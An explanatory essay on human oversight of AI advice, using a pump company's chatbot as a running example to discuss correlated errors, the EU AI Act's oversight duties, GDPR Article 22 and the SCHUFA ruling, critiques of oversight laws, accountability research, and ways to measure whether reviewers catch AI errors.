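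Having more possible explanations makes agreement rarer but more informative. Suppose the buyer and the chatbot are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. With two possible explanations, they agree in 52% of cases and are right in 69% of those. With four, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three, they agree in 41% of cases and are right in 87% of those. Because they disagree more often, the operations manager would have to read 59 files in every 100 instead of 48.

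These figures are too optimistic if the buyer and the chatbot are relying only on the same emails. She might therefore gain more independence by calling another of the foundry's customers before the first step than by following any rule about who answers first.

Keeping errors separate is useful even if no one ever learns the right answer, so it also helps with interpretive judgments. The size of the benefit may differ, because it depends on how often the buyer, the manager and the chatbot are right, which the company can't measure. If they disagree about whose losses should count, the manager can make the decision, but that doesn't make it correct. The whole procedure would take more time than it is worth for most late deliveries. It makes more sense before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as moving half the company's orders to another foundry.

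## Laws and accountability rules for human oversight

No law requires the pump company to follow a procedure like this one when it asks a chatbot why its castings are late. European law does regulate AI advice about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or investigate, and it relies heavily on a human who can overrule the AI. Whether people can do what these laws expect is disputed. A company can also decide what its own staff must answer for, and record how much they rely on AI.

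### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment, consumer credit scoring and policing, and AI that helps judges interpret facts and law. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations that people use to make decisions.

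*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. It adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person between the AI and the decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

These duties concern what overseers are able to do, and neither article requires them to form their own view first. A recruiter could understand automation bias, have full authority to override the AI's rankings, and still accept every one.

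The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them would reject a false match 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm it only 16% of the time. If they always misjudge the same faces, both will confirm it 40% of the time, so the second check adds nothing. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks seem disproportionate.

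Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office could therefore use an older scoring tool until then without meeting Article 14.

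The pump company's chatbot would probably never fall under Article 14, because explaining a supplier's delays is not on the high-risk list. Evaluating the buyer's performance would be. Article 4 already applies to nearly every company that uses AI in the EU. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but the Omnibus now requires them only to take measures to support it. A European pump maker would have to do something to help the buyer understand chatbots, but it would not have to find out how she uses them.

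### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

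The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each loan refusal. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it kept the details secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

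The Court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it seriously affected her. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. To assess the effect, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would owe them none because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

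Under this ruling, the legal status of advice depends on how recipients use it. The same score could count as a decision if lenders almost always follow it, and as information if they weigh it against other evidence. But the Court set no percentage, and a high refusal rate doesn't show how much the score mattered. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them anyway, the score changed about five decisions, but if they would have refused only 40, it changed about 55.

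Article 22 protects people, not companies, so the foundry couldn't use it against the pump maker. The Court's reasoning might also apply if a manager routinely adopted a chatbot's assessments of employees, but its ruling was about credit scores.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped this change in an early compromise draft. They agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final law still has to be negotiated (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

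### The case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. They took three approaches, and Green argues that none of them reliably protects people:

| What the policy calls for | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made solely by machine | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
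| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

Green argues that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. London police thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

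Some regulators treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that human reviewers aren't really checking its output, which implies that good reviewers should regularly disagree. Green replies that if an algorithm needs that many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green also argues that oversight gives cover to flawed systems and shifts blame to the people with the least power over them. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The AI Act could produce similar disputes. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed instructions will matter.

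Courts can rely on human oversight that may not exist. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence has no use. That criticism seems too strong, since a score can affect some sentences without determining any of them. But a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence, because judges may not be able to tell how much it affected them.

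Green would keep humans involved in decisions. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

### Replies and later evidence

The American judges and Dutch civil servants described earlier showed little sign of deferring to algorithms, so Green's account of overseers who defer too much doesn't apply in every setting. This is only a partial defense of oversight, because judges who largely ignore a tool aren't correcting it either.

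Laws may also have improved since Green's survey. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors a system and can intervene. Article 22 seems to call for a human in the loop. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and the paper argues that well-run monitoring could protect people better than having someone merely sign each decision. But it concedes that thresholds for effectiveness are hard to set when nobody knows what counts as safe enough. Green similarly complains that no policy defines "meaningful".

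*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a more demanding standard than Article 14, under which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. An official with both could still be exhausted or mainly concerned with avoiding blame, and interface design can't fix either problem.

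*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, is the most direct later test. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. This supports Green's doubts about unaided reviewers, among professionals doing a familiar kind of work. But the study tested people's ability to oversee AI, not the effect of a legal duty to do so, and nobody can compare organizations before and after Article 14 until it applies.

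Green's remedy needs testing too. A public body could approve a weak justification as easily as a tired official approves a score. His demand for evidence before adoption is still the most useful part of the argument, because the procedures in the previous section had such different effects. A law that requires only human review would permit even the procedures that didn't work.

### Answering for the outcome or for the reasoning

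The pump company's finance director can hold the buyer accountable for whether her reading of the foundry turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or for how she reached it, whatever happened afterwards (process accountability).

A few outcomes are a poor guide to how good someone's judgment is. Over ten cases, a buyer who is right 60% of the time has about a two-in-five chance of doing at least as well as one who is right 70% of the time. Holding a buyer accountable for outcomes may also encourage her to follow the chatbot to protect herself, as with the radiologists and mock jurors.

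In early experiments, process accountability worked better than outcome accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) had students allocate a company's marketing money, then told them that the product they had backed was doing badly. Students who expected to justify their decision process put less new money into that product than students who expected to answer for results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that answering for one's procedure improved some aspects of probability judgments, while answering for outcomes did not. A buyer who has told everyone that the foundry is bluffing might find it easier to change her mind if her boss judges her mainly on how she weighs the evidence.

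The form of process accountability also matters. In a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. A buyer who knows that the finance director suspects a bankruptcy may just look for reasons to agree.

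A longer study by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) complicates this. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did more to help people share useful knowledge, and combining the two kept some of the benefits of each. Unlike the buyer, the forecasters had questions with definite answers and could learn from their scores.

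Accountability for results can also reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Their task also had correct answers, so it seems reasonable for the pump company to judge delivery forecasts by results, and explanations mostly by reasoning.

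All these experiments predate chatbots that could write the justification. If the director asks for a page of reasons, the buyer can get one from a chatbot in seconds, and it may be better written than her own. A short conversation would be harder to fake. The director could ask the buyer which fact would change her mind, or what she learned about the foundry outside the chat.

### Checking how much people rely on AI

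An organization can't tell from good written reasons alone whether its reviewers catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, argues that organizations need ways to evaluate whether their oversight works.

An organization could record what people think before they see the AI's answer. Suppose two buyers each handle 40 late suppliers, and each rejects the chatbot's reading twice. The first buyer had independently reached the same reading as the chatbot in 38 cases and kept her own view in the other two. The second had agreed with it in only 24 cases and switched to its reading in 14 of the remaining 16. Both end up agreeing with the chatbot in 38 cases, so the company needs a record of their first judgments to see that the chatbot changed more than a third of the second buyer's conclusions.

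The record of a buyer's first answer is easy to fake, because she can consult a chatbot on her phone before writing it or make it too vague to contradict. The experiments on judging first found only small gains in final accuracy, and there seems to be no good test of companies keeping such records routinely.

Override rates are cheaper to collect but say less. In the earlier notation, an AI is right with probability a, and a reviewer fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. On yes-or-no questions:

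override rate = (1 − a)f + ab

Two reviewers can override an AI equally often and have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who corrects half of its errors and leaves its right answers alone overrides it in 10% of cases and raises accuracy to 90%. A reviewer who corrects no errors and replaces an eighth of its right answers with wrong ones has the same override rate but lowers accuracy to 70%. A sudden fall in the override rate may still be worth investigating, since it could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading.

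If managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it by changing details that don't matter. Staff who use a chatbot can also avoid overrides by rewording a question until the answer matches their own view. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Green lists this requirement among the practices that researchers should evaluate. It makes accepting the AI's advice easier than overriding it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where staff accepted the advice, would avoid this problem.

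Labels in briefings show which readings came from AI, so the finance director can tell when two reports share a source. They may not make those readings less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the messages, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. A useful label would list which claims came from the AI, which documents it was given and who checked the claims. Labels don't help if staff leave them off or put "AI may have assisted" on everything. The AI Act's transparency rules don't require labels on an internal report about a foundry, because their disclosure duty for text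 covers only material published to inform the public.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them errors the organization already knows about. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. The pump company could take old cases whose outcome is known, such as a supplier that went bankrupt, and mix right and wrong AI explanations of them into the buyer's work. It needs both kinds because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It also needs many cases. A buyer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has caught 60%, but her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

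Some evidence suggests that encountering errors makes people more careful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced an automated aid failing during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study had only 24 participants. Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images, the searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A buyer who catches most errors during a month full of planted ones may miss more when real errors are rare, which they will be if the AI is good.

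Reviewers can game the test by learning what planted cases look like and warning one another. Someone also has to remove each planted error before it reaches a real decision. A test with known answers can't directly measure how well the buyer would spot a bad interpretation of a situation that nobody has yet explained.

The results can still show where responsibility lies. If one buyer misses errors that her colleagues catch, she may need training or more time. If almost everyone misses them, the problem is more likely the tool, the workload or the review procedure, and the managers who chose those should answer for them.
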